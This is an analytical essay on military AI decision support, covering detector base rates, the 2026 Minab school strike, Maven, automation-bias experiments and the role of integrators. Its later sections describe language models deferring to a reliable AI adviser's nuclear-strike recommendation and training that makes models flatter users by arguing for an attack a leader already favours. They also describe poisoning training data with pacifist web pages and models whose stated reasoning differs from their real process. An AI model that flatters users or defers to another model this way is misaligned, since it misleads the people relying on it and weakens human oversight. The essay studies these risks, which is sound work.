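The detector is identical in the first two rows, and its developers could truthfully report the same sensitivity and specificity for both places. But an operator who learned at the front that about four in five alarms were right would find that more than four in five were wrong in the town. Civilian vehicles are so much more common there that the 5 percent wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90 percent of military vehicles correctly flagged.

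If the developers knew the proportion of military vehicles, they could adjust for this by making the detector require stronger evidence before it raised an alarm, though it would then miss more real targets. Local troops and intelligence officers are likely to have a rough idea of the proportion, but they may not realise that the developers need it, because a figure such as "95 percent specificity" sounds like a property of the machine that holds everywhere.

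Bad weather and poor visibility have made real systems less accurate too. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In adverse conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for a system that has changed so much, and they don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so we can't use them to calculate how many of Maven's alarms were correct. It would also help to know how much the analysts' accuracy fell in the same conditions.

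In war, the enemy also changes the data on purpose. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Drone crews see new camouflage as soon as the enemy starts using it. But a detector can handle it only after someone has collected and labelled examples and retrained the software, and by then the enemy may have changed the camouflage again.

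### Outdated facts: the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from at least 156 to 182. The lower figure comes from a UN fact-finding mission, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), and the higher one from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, a figure quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026). American senators put the number of children killed at 120 in a letter published by Senator Cortez Masto's office (2026). Airwars, a research group that documents civilian deaths by name and age, counts more than 100 schoolchildren in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP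 reconstructs a US strike*.

The evidence points to the United States, which has not formally accepted responsibility. The military's first assessments indicated within a week that an American strike had hit the school, according to unnamed sources in Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (July 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that it was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). President Trump told Fox News in July that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but also suggested, without giving evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the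 site could be AI-generated.

According to YAC News, the mission concluded that a Tomahawk cruise missile had been aimed at the school. The strike could still have been a mistake, since whoever set the coordinates may have believed that the building was something else.

#### What the record left out

Publicly available satellite images show that in 2013 the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps were part of one compound. Builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

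The American target record apparently still described the building as military. Most public information about this comes from unnamed officials. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the people who prepared the targets appeared to have used outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch cites a report that Central Command officers took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data.

At least three warnings seem to have existed. The earliest came from an analyst who flagged changes at the site in 2019. According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, nobody saw the analyst's note because the military's systems did not exchange information. But in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) writes that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. Connecting the systems would address the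 problem if nobody saw the note, but not if somebody read it and approved the target anyway.

A separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, but its findings never reached the target database, according to a source in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources say that the target-preparation software carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

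This last warning was much less informative than the others, because the alerts showed only that the intelligence was old, whereas the analyst and the surveillance tool had detected a change at this particular site. If many Iranian targets carried the same alert, it gave commanders little reason to recheck Minab in particular. They would have had to recheck every old target or accept some risk on each, and it seems they accepted the risk.

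#### The inquiries

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. Central Command then held on to it. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because it needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, two dozen senators demanded the full report, including an unclassified version for the public. By mid-October the Pentagon had published nothing, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not be released until after the November 3 midterms at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

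As of early July, analysts had also not begun the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. CNN's sources call this unprecedented and suspect that leaders feared an embarrassing result, because a DIA review a year earlier had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said that the independent investigation replaced the review and that the two could not run at the same time. Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran.

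#### Whether AI played a part

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign blame the people who compile target lists. Early suspicion had fallen on AI. They say the compound was probably a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list the military has built up over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. People check each target again in the last day or two before a strike. They can ask for software that compares new satellite images with old ones, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for this comparison for Minab.

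Other accounts give AI a larger role in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. None of this shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. But software could still have contributed by ranking the entries on an old target list, because the ranking affects which of them the military attacks.

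After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The changes suggest that it did little of this in February. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it catches may remain there and affect the next program that uses them.

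Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people, and even an internet search might have revealed the school. This is plausible if somebody had told the software to search, but software that relied on the military's own record would have repeated the error.

### Purpose, law and local custom

Even if the record had been current and had correctly labelled the building as a school, a commander would still have needed information that databases seldom include, such as what the data is meant to be used for. A 70 percent chance that a building holds soldiers may be enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look but far too low to justify a missile strike. The software produces the same 70 percent in both cases, and its developers may have had only reconnaissance in mind.

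Legal status is just as hard to store, because it depends on what people are doing in a place. Experts told the Washington Post that the school and a nearby clinic would not be legitimate targets even if they stood inside the larger military compound. But a school can lose its protection while fighters launch attacks from it, and Hegseth alleged at a briefing in March that this was happening at schools in Iran. Human Rights Watch points out that attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target. Military lawyers examine the American target list, and military experts told Albergotti that the building would have been removed if anyone had identified it as a school. But lawyers who work from the same record as everyone else will approve a target that the record wrongly describes.

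Custom is easier to overlook because it is obvious to those who live by it. February 28, 2026 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran but not in the United States. There is no public evidence that this difference affected the planning, and people who took the building for a naval facility had no reason to think about school hours. But a planner who assumed that a school would be empty on a Saturday would have made a serious mistake that any parent in Minab could have corrected.

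A Pentagon programme that began in 2022 called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths, though some of these officials may have been defending their own work. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the Central Command team that dealt with civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

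Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian protection work, and that it scrapped a database of records. Such an assistant may help a small team get through its files faster, but it cannot make up for information that nobody gathers any more.

General-purpose language models have an advantage here because a planner can type in the missing context, such as the rules of engagement, the date of the last satellite image or the purpose of a summary. Denning and Arquilla's claim that machines are "context free" therefore no longer holds for context that somebody has put into words. But the planner still has to know which facts matter, and people are most likely to leave out the ones that seem too obvious to mention.

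Models also contain general knowledge that nobody typed in, which in a good model probably includes the fact that Iranian children go to school on Saturdays. To use that fact at Minab, the model would have had to connect it with a building labeled in its documents as a naval facility. If it had received ten documents with that label, an accurate summary would have repeated it. If the summary also left out the documents' dates, it might have made the error harder to spot by removing the main sign that they were old.

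Such errors are hard to quantify. Maven's accuracy figures concern objects in images, so they don't measure how often a language model misreads an order or fills a gap in a report with a guess. A model's scores on civilian work are not much more useful, for the same reason that the imaginary detector's record at the front did not predict how it would perform in the town. Testers could get a useful measurement by giving the current model real staff work with an important fact removed, then counting how often it asked for the fact, flagged the gap or carried on regardless.

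More capable models will make fewer mistakes with the information they have, but greater capability does not supply a fact missing from every source they can reach. Albergotti wrote in March 2026 that language models could not yet make targeting decisions on their own. Even a model that could would depend on someone noticing the new wall and play area at Minab, and on that observation reaching the model.

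### Why the output looks just as confident

A system that lacks context usually gives no outward sign of it. At Dhahran the computer calculated a precise area of sky, found no missile there and so did not engage. Target coordinates have the same number of digits whether somebody checked the building last week or ten years ago. A language model can write as fluently about a site when its only source is an outdated file as when it has good information.

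Image classifiers also attach a percentage to their answers, which operators may easily take for the chance that the answer is right. Many classifiers produce this percentage with a final formula called softmax, which converts raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the imaginary detector has two categories, military and civilian, and gives a snow-covered tractor a raw score of 6 for military and 2 for civilian. Softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives about 403 for military and 7 for civilian. It then divides each result by their total, so the detector reports that the tractor is military with 98 percent confidence.

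That calculation doesn't measure whether the detector was trained on images of tractors in snow. The two percentages must add up to 100, so an unfamiliar image cannot get a low score in both categories. The result is also the same whether one vehicle in five in the area is military or one in a hundred. So a stated confidence of 98 percent may be badly wrong over the town, even if it is roughly right on the developers' test images.

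Denning and Arquilla go too far, though, in ruling out any warning. Engineers can add a separate check that compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Such a check might well detect the snow. It would probably miss the move from the front to the town if it examined images one at a time, because each vehicle would look normal. It also would not have flagged the Minab record, which presumably had the same format as every other entry on the list.

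To catch those errors, the system needs information from outside the data it is evaluating, such as a local count of military vehicles or the date when somebody last looked at a building. An alarm set to go off 20 hours after the last restart would have been enough at Dhahran. The software for preparing targets in Iran reportedly did have an alarm for old intelligence, which went off before the strike on the school.

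## When operators rely on a system too much or too little

A correct alarm achieves nothing if people ignore it, as reportedly happened before the strike on Minab. Bad advice from a decision-support system does most of its harm when someone follows it. Researchers have spent decades studying how people respond to automated advice, often in aviation and medicine. Experiments with soldiers are newer, and their results conflict on whether soldiers trust machines too much or too little.

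### How reliance goes wrong

Users of medical software have shown both kinds of automation bias in the laboratory. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants used software that warned of possible prescribing errors. They made errors of omission when they missed a mistake because no alert appeared, and errors of commission when they acted on an alert that was clinically wrong. Harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to either, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software to eliminate the bias would also have removed a large benefit.

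Long success makes both kinds of error more likely. An operator who checks a system a hundred times and always finds it right learns that checking is wasted effort, which is reasonable as long as nothing changes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, which suggests that occasional failures keep people alert.

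A more accurate system can still be safer even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and its operator never catches the error, one mistake gets through per hundred decisions. If another system is right 80 times in 100 and its operator catches half the errors, ten mistakes get through.

Sometimes people should not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even elite pilots can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. But few other military tasks are nearly the same every time, as a catapult launch is.

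Algorithm aversion often starts when an operator sees the system make a mistake. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed Australian trainee officers video clips in which AI labelled people and objects, sometimes wrongly. Many said they stopped trusting the labels, including the correct ones, after the first mistake they noticed. People notice errors most easily when they can already tell what they are looking at, so operators may stop trusting a system on easy cases but still trust it on hard ones, where they don't notice its errors.

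### How the errors add up

The damage from these habits depends on how often the advice is right. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. Let p be the share of advice that is correct, u the rate at which the operator rejects correct advice (underuse) and o the rate at which the operator accepts wrong advice (overuse). Then:

team accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

The operator decides correctly either by accepting right advice, in a share p(1 − u) of cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, in a share (1 − p)(1 − o). Rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer only because there are two possible answers.

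Suppose an operator rejects 10 percent of correct advice and accepts 60 percent of wrong advice. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 85 percent. In an unfamiliar setting where the system is right only 60 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70 percent, even though the operator accepts and rejects advice at the same rates.

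The table compares this operator with three others.

| Operator | Familiar setting (p = 0.9) | Unfamiliar setting (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice (u = 0, o = 1) | 90% | 60% |
| Trusts too readily (u = 0.1, o = 0.6) | 85% | 70% |
| Is suspicious of everything (u = 0.3, o = 0.3) | 70% | 70% |
| Is better at spotting wrong advice (u = 0.1, o = 0.3) | 88% | 82% |

In the familiar setting, the operator who never questions the system has the best record. A commander who judged operators by their results would therefore have no reason to correct this one until the unit moved somewhere new, where the same operator would do worst. A team whose operator is generally suspicious of the system does 15 percentage points worse in the familiar setting than one whose operator trusts too readily, and no better in the unfamiliar one. Operators need to tell good advice from bad, which requires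 some evidence apart from the advice itself.

The formula counts every mistake equally, though shooting down an airliner is far worse than tracking a harmless drone for too long. It also treats u and o as fixed, but both change with the operator's experience and workload, and with how hard the advice is to check. Researchers can estimate u and o in experiments, but only if they know which advice was wrong.

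### What a little knowledge of AI does

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft that were partly obscured, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

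In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and the advice was either right or wrong. These options made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so about half of the advice was wrong.

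Participants switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into one score, and estimated how often people with different scores would switch answers on an algorithm's advice. The rate was 20 percent for those with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

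In the raw data, however, people with roughly average scores were the most likely to switch, not beginners. In the statistical model, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, which is higher than at least three quarters of the participants scored. The decline at the highest scores is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Other factors had similar or smaller effects. People who got every practice round right switched answers on an algorithm's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

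The main weakness is that the curve counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows how easily people are swayed rather than how often they are wrongly swayed. In an additional analysis of people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This is better evidence than the curve that knowing more about AI helps people use it well, though it covers only part of the sample.

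### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

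They counted errors rather than switches in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

| Easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

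The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate the problem because they are shares of all these rounds, including those with correct advice. The bottom row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and participants' background in and attitudes to AI. On this measure too, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the algorithm. The uncertainty is considerable (the cadets' 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent), but the two groups' intervals do not overlap.

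Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and about equally so. There is reason to doubt this, because their table seems to include rounds in which participants had agreed with the algorithm from the start. The study had 702 people, each with five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions. That makes about 1,560 easier rounds with algorithmic advice in total, close to the 1,592 in the table. Participants who already had the right answer were apparently counted as averse for keeping it, although they had no reason to switch.

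The true rate of aversion must then be lower than 45 percent. The cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so their answers before seeing the advice probably matched it more often when it was correct. If so, the cadets may have been less averse than the public.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. But once the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet, neither background in AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The difference could come from military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became familiar to many more people. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy.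 To show that training caused the difference, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a course, or randomly assign some people to take it.

The sample also limits the result. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and cadets lack the years of experience that lead serving officers to trust or distrust particular machines. Participants had only seconds to decide, as soldiers sometimes do, but mistakes had no consequences for them. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

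The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* therefore overstates the study's findings. In the article, Horowitz says more cautiously that training against automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the American military.

### Soldiers deciding whether to attack

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a more realistic task and many more military participants. The researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. As Shereshevsky describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially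 if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail. They found no evidence of automation bias.

This seems to conflict with reports from Gaza that operators approved the suggestions of Lavender, the Israeli system that flags people for possible attack, in as little as 20 seconds. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, wondered whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues instead doubt the early reports. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and think the use of Lavender more likely reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

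If they are right, both findings can be true. Individual soldiers may distrust an algorithm and still approve its targets quickly because their orders, workload or the rules of engagement leave them little choice. In that case the command is relying too much on the system, and an experiment on individual judgment won't detect it.

The Israeli result also measures something different from the American ones. It shows that soldiers preferred a human source to a machine, but their reluctance was a mistake only if the machine was the better guide, which the result does not show. Nor does it show how often the same soldiers would approve a wrong recommendation from AI. The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason, since more approvals are an improvement if the recommendations are sound but a danger if the detail merely makes weak ones more persuasive.

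The Australian experiment did have right answers. Each of the 81 trainee officers played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect a patrol in an area where some civilians carry guns. In each of 12 clips lasting about 20 seconds, a person appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee chose whether to shoot. The AI label was correct, incorrect or absent. The first round showed clear footage to 54 trainees, and the second showed a dimmer, blurred version to 27 others.

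The labels had no statistically significant effect on either group. Trainees made the right decision 78 percent of the time with clear footage and 69 percent with blurred footage, and they were usually confident even when wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both fears and hopes about such labels may be premature.

The trainees' mistakes about a camera are more worrying than that conclusion suggests. For the clear footage, the statistical model estimates that trainees chose correctly 94 percent of the time when a person in military clothing produced a rifle, but only 32 percent when the object was an unusually shaped camera. That means they shot about two thirds of the people holding the camera. The paper describes the trainees as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. A correct label could have prevented many of the shootings, but on average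 trainees given correct labels did no better than those given wrong ones.

Half the labels were wrong, which made them no better than a coin toss, so the trainees had good reason to ignore them and weren't showing an irrational aversion. About half the advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong. Soldiers might respond quite differently to a system that was right nine times in ten. The Australian researchers suggest setting the AI's reliability at 80 percent in future experiments. Their blurred round also had only 27 people, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

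Civilian research suggests that an aid's effect depends on its reliability and the difficulty of the task. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid made people more accurate on difficult tasks, while an unreliable one was no better than none. On easy tasks, aids made no difference. This fits the Australian result, since many trainees found the clips slow and the threats obvious.

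### Whether training helps

The experiment in Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* is the clearest demonstration of overreliance after success, and of a possible remedy. It took 113 people through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they read 25 warning indicators, estimated the risk of a North Korean attack and decided within 105 seconds whether to strike first. They learned the outcome after each of the first four crises. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but an AI adviser put the chance of attack at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

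Among participants whose adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an adviser. In a third group, which had earlier seen the adviser wildly overestimate the risk in one crisis, 9.1 percent launched. Seeing one failure seems to have made people judge the evidence for themselves again.

These percentages correspond to small numbers of people (11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44). Most participants said they had no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same advice from a human, so some participants might have deferred to any adviser with a good record. Tao points out that real officers might be more careful because of the stakes, or more trusting after months of good experience instead of four rounds.

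Tao also ran the simulation on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models that are now old, ten times each per condition. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the final crisis. After a reliable adviser recommended launching, GPT-3.5 did so in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. An armed force that uses one model to check another should therefore be careful about showing the checking model the other model's answer.

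The American and Australian results together show why training with failures is difficult to get right. In Tao's simulation, a single error made people less likely to follow bad advice, but many of the Australian trainees said that a single error had made them distrust good advice too. The final crisis in Tao's simulation could not reveal this side effect because the system's advice was wrong. In terms of the formula, the training lowered o, but nobody measured whether it raised u. A fair test would include later rounds in which the system was right and the operator's own impression was mistaken.

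Such training should probably also show operators when a system fails, not only that it can fail. An operator who has seen a detector mistake tractors for tanks in snow knows to check its tank reports more carefully in those conditions. If operators see only random errors, they learn to doubt everything, like the suspicious operator in the table, and get no better at telling good advice from bad.

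The medical paper *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the remedies for over-reliance tested so far have had little success, even those meant to make people verify the automated advice. Giving operators more information does not always help either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who managed uncrewed vehicles used an automated aid no more accurately when it displayed its confidence. Greater transparency did help, so what operators learn about the system seems to matter more than its displayed confidence.

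### Trust in the people behind the system

None of these experiments measures trust in developers separately from trust in the system. Horowitz and Kahn define confidence in AI partly as faith in the people who program and test it, as opposed to personal experience with the technology. But their questionnaire covers AI in general, with statements such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister", and does not mention who made the algorithm.

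The description of how much testing the adviser had received is a better clue, because participants had to take it on trust. The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, whether human or algorithm, was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were relying on an assurance that had no bearing on its accuracy. In a real unit, relying on such assurances would be sensible if the people vouching for the system were honest and had tested it in similar conditions. Otherwise it would make the cadets easier to mislead than people who ignored such claims.

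A developer's assurances, such as test reports, may also fail to persuade the soldiers who doubt a system most. In the nine-country experiment, the description of testing mainly influenced participants who trusted AI more than average, and made little difference to those who already distrusted it.

Senior officers seem to care about who oversees a system. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying the features of a hypothetical AI used for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and when a human kept some control. International oversight also increased their trust, which suggests that they were judging the institutions around the machine as well as its performance. But the survey recorded what officers said about hypothetical systems, not whether they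 would follow one. Lushenko also defines trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably, which leaves out trust in its makers.

The nearest civilian evidence comes from business. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* cites research co-authored by Kate Kellogg, including an experiment at the fashion company Tapestry, which found that people's views of an algorithm's advice depend on what they know about how it works and was created. Contrary to earlier assumptions, people did not always prefer a model whose reasoning they could see. If this holds in armed forces, soldiers might accept an opaque system from developers they know and reject a transparent one from a company they distrust.

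Researchers could test this with the aircraft task by keeping the algorithm's accuracy constant and changing only what participants hear about its developers. One group could be told that the company had reported a serious fault in an earlier version, and another that it had concealed the fault until users found it. If the second group rejected correct advice more often, the difference would show how much a developer's dishonesty reduces the benefit users get from a system that works.

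## Integrators, feedback from the field and responsibility for failures

Soldiers mostly learn about a system's developers second-hand, usually from an integrator, who tells them how the company tested its software and tells the company what soldiers need. Müller and colleagues argue that nobody could use military AI responsibly without integrators, yet official documents tend to overlook them. NATO's summary of its AI strategy, for instance, mentions integration only when it discusses making systems work together. The article by Müller and colleagues is conceptual, with no interviews or experiments. It concerns decisions to go to war, so parts of it apply poorly to decisions in battle.

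### From first specification to shutdown

An integrator's work should begin before the system exists. Political and military leaders bring a problem they hope technology will solve, and the integrator tells them what is feasible, such as whether AI could run in a place with few resources. The integrator also gives developers the military background they need to choose a suitable model. The leaders, integrators and developers then write the specification together and work with the intelligence services to find relevant data.

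After testing, integrators fit the system into the existing chain of decisions and check that it adds to what analysts already provide. They train end users to interpret the results, and they pass users' comments back to the developers. Once the system is running, somebody has to maintain it, update it and plan how to switch it off without disrupting everything connected to it.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the lack of an integrator with an incident from March 2025. Senior American officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's iPhone had stored a wrong number after suggesting an update to a contact, and there was no check on who was in the chat. A trained integrator would probably have noticed this, though it is less certain that the officials would have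 listened.

Lieutenant Colonel Kenton Satterwhite does part of an integrator's job at the Army Software Factory, a unit that writes software for soldiers. According to the U.S. Army's *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory*, he leads six software teams without being a software expert and tells them whom they should talk to. "I speak Army, that is my value to the teams," he says. Müller and colleagues expect integrators to have extensive technical knowledge as well. An officer who knows whom to call may help programmers more than another engineer would, but may not notice when the programmers overstate what their software can do.

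### What gets in integrators' way

Integrators often join projects late. If developers have already built the model, an integrator can only adapt the organisation to it. Operators face the same problem in waterfall development. Integrators' low rank makes this worse, especially if they are on temporary contracts, and Müller and colleagues worry that they will keep quiet about risks.

There may also be too few users to test with. Software companies often compare two versions of a screen by showing each to many people. If four ministers try one version and four try the other, a single misreading changes that group's error rate by 25 percentage points. An election may also replace all eight ministers before the next trial. And no one can find out what would have happened if a government had decided differently about a war. Both problems are much smaller in combat units, which may have hundreds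 of operators who can sometimes learn whether the vehicle on the screen was a tank.

Users may want something simpler than the task allows. In a 2003 American experiment with planning software, quoted by Müller and colleagues, users kept asking for "one simple way to enter the statement" and avoided the more flexible method the task required. An integrator who agrees to such requests may hide uncertainty the user needs to see.

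Müller and colleagues want forces to treat integrators' posts as safety-critical and to give integrators better contract conditions, compulsory training and arranged discussions with users. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) told every service chief and combatant commander to name an AI Integration Lead within 30 days. This addresses the problem of rank, because someone chosen by a top commander should be harder to ignore. But the leads' job is to develop AI alongside new ways of fighting. The department also tells staff in the memo to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", so a lead who advised against using a system would be arguing against that instruction.

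### Ten pillars and an off-the-shelf language model

Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars", or sets of questions, for integrators, adapted from a guide for mathematicians. They apply the pillars to an imaginary government that wants to use an ordinary commercial language model to summarise, translate and analyse material for decisions on war.

The integrator first asks whether the government should use such a model. Müller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models sometimes escalated crises suddenly and more than people did. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study gives a reason to test the current ones but doesn't show how they behave. The integrator may still conclude that the existing process, which uses no language model, works better.

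Trust also depends on the training data, which the buyer can rarely inspect. An enemy could try to influence a model by filling millions of web pages with the sentence "never attack country X". Even without sabotage, the data may contain too much about wars that went well.

The buyer can adjust the model with extra training on specialised material (fine-tuning) but cannot rebuild its core. Training rewards answers that users like, and the resulting tendency to please them may survive fine-tuning. A leader who already favours an attack may therefore receive a persuasive case for it. The integrator can add human checks, but if these are too much trouble, a powerful user may switch to the free public version, which lacks them.

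Leading developers publish long reports on how new models performed in tests, so Müller and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that off-the-shelf models come with practically no documentation. But those reports cannot cover a particular ministry's files and procedures, so the integrator still has to tell users what has changed in their version and where it performs badly.

Checking an answer is harder. The integrator could make the model give reasons that include facts a person can verify. The facts are more useful than the reasons, because a model's account of its reasoning sometimes differs from the process that produced the answer. Müller and colleagues suggest comparing the account with the process, but the buyer of a closed commercial model usually cannot see its internal workings. Their more practical suggestion is to have separate software compare the model's output with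 military and legal doctrine and alert users to any conflict.

The model may also be biased towards the interests and outlook of the company or country that made it. In the last pillar, which covers emergencies, Müller and colleagues recommend a central way to shut the model down and several independent human verifications before any attack based on its advice. Those verifications would have to use different evidence, because three officers who all read the same summary provide little more than one check.

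Müller and colleagues say the pillars have already been tried and tested in industry, research and teaching, but they don't compare projects that used the pillars with projects that did not. Their ratings of what developers, integrators and users each do well come from their own experience. The pillars are best read as a list of questions that someone should have to answer before a system goes into use, though nobody has yet shown that asking them prevents accidents.

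### How reports from the field should reach developers

Once a force is using a system, its developers depend on users to tell them how it behaves. A useful report begins with a log that the software keeps automatically. For the hypothetical vehicle detector, the log would hold the image, the software version, the score, the time and place, and the operator's response. The operator adds what the software could not record, such as that the object labelled an armoured vehicle was pulling a plough. For a language model, the log should include the question, the documents supplied and the answer.

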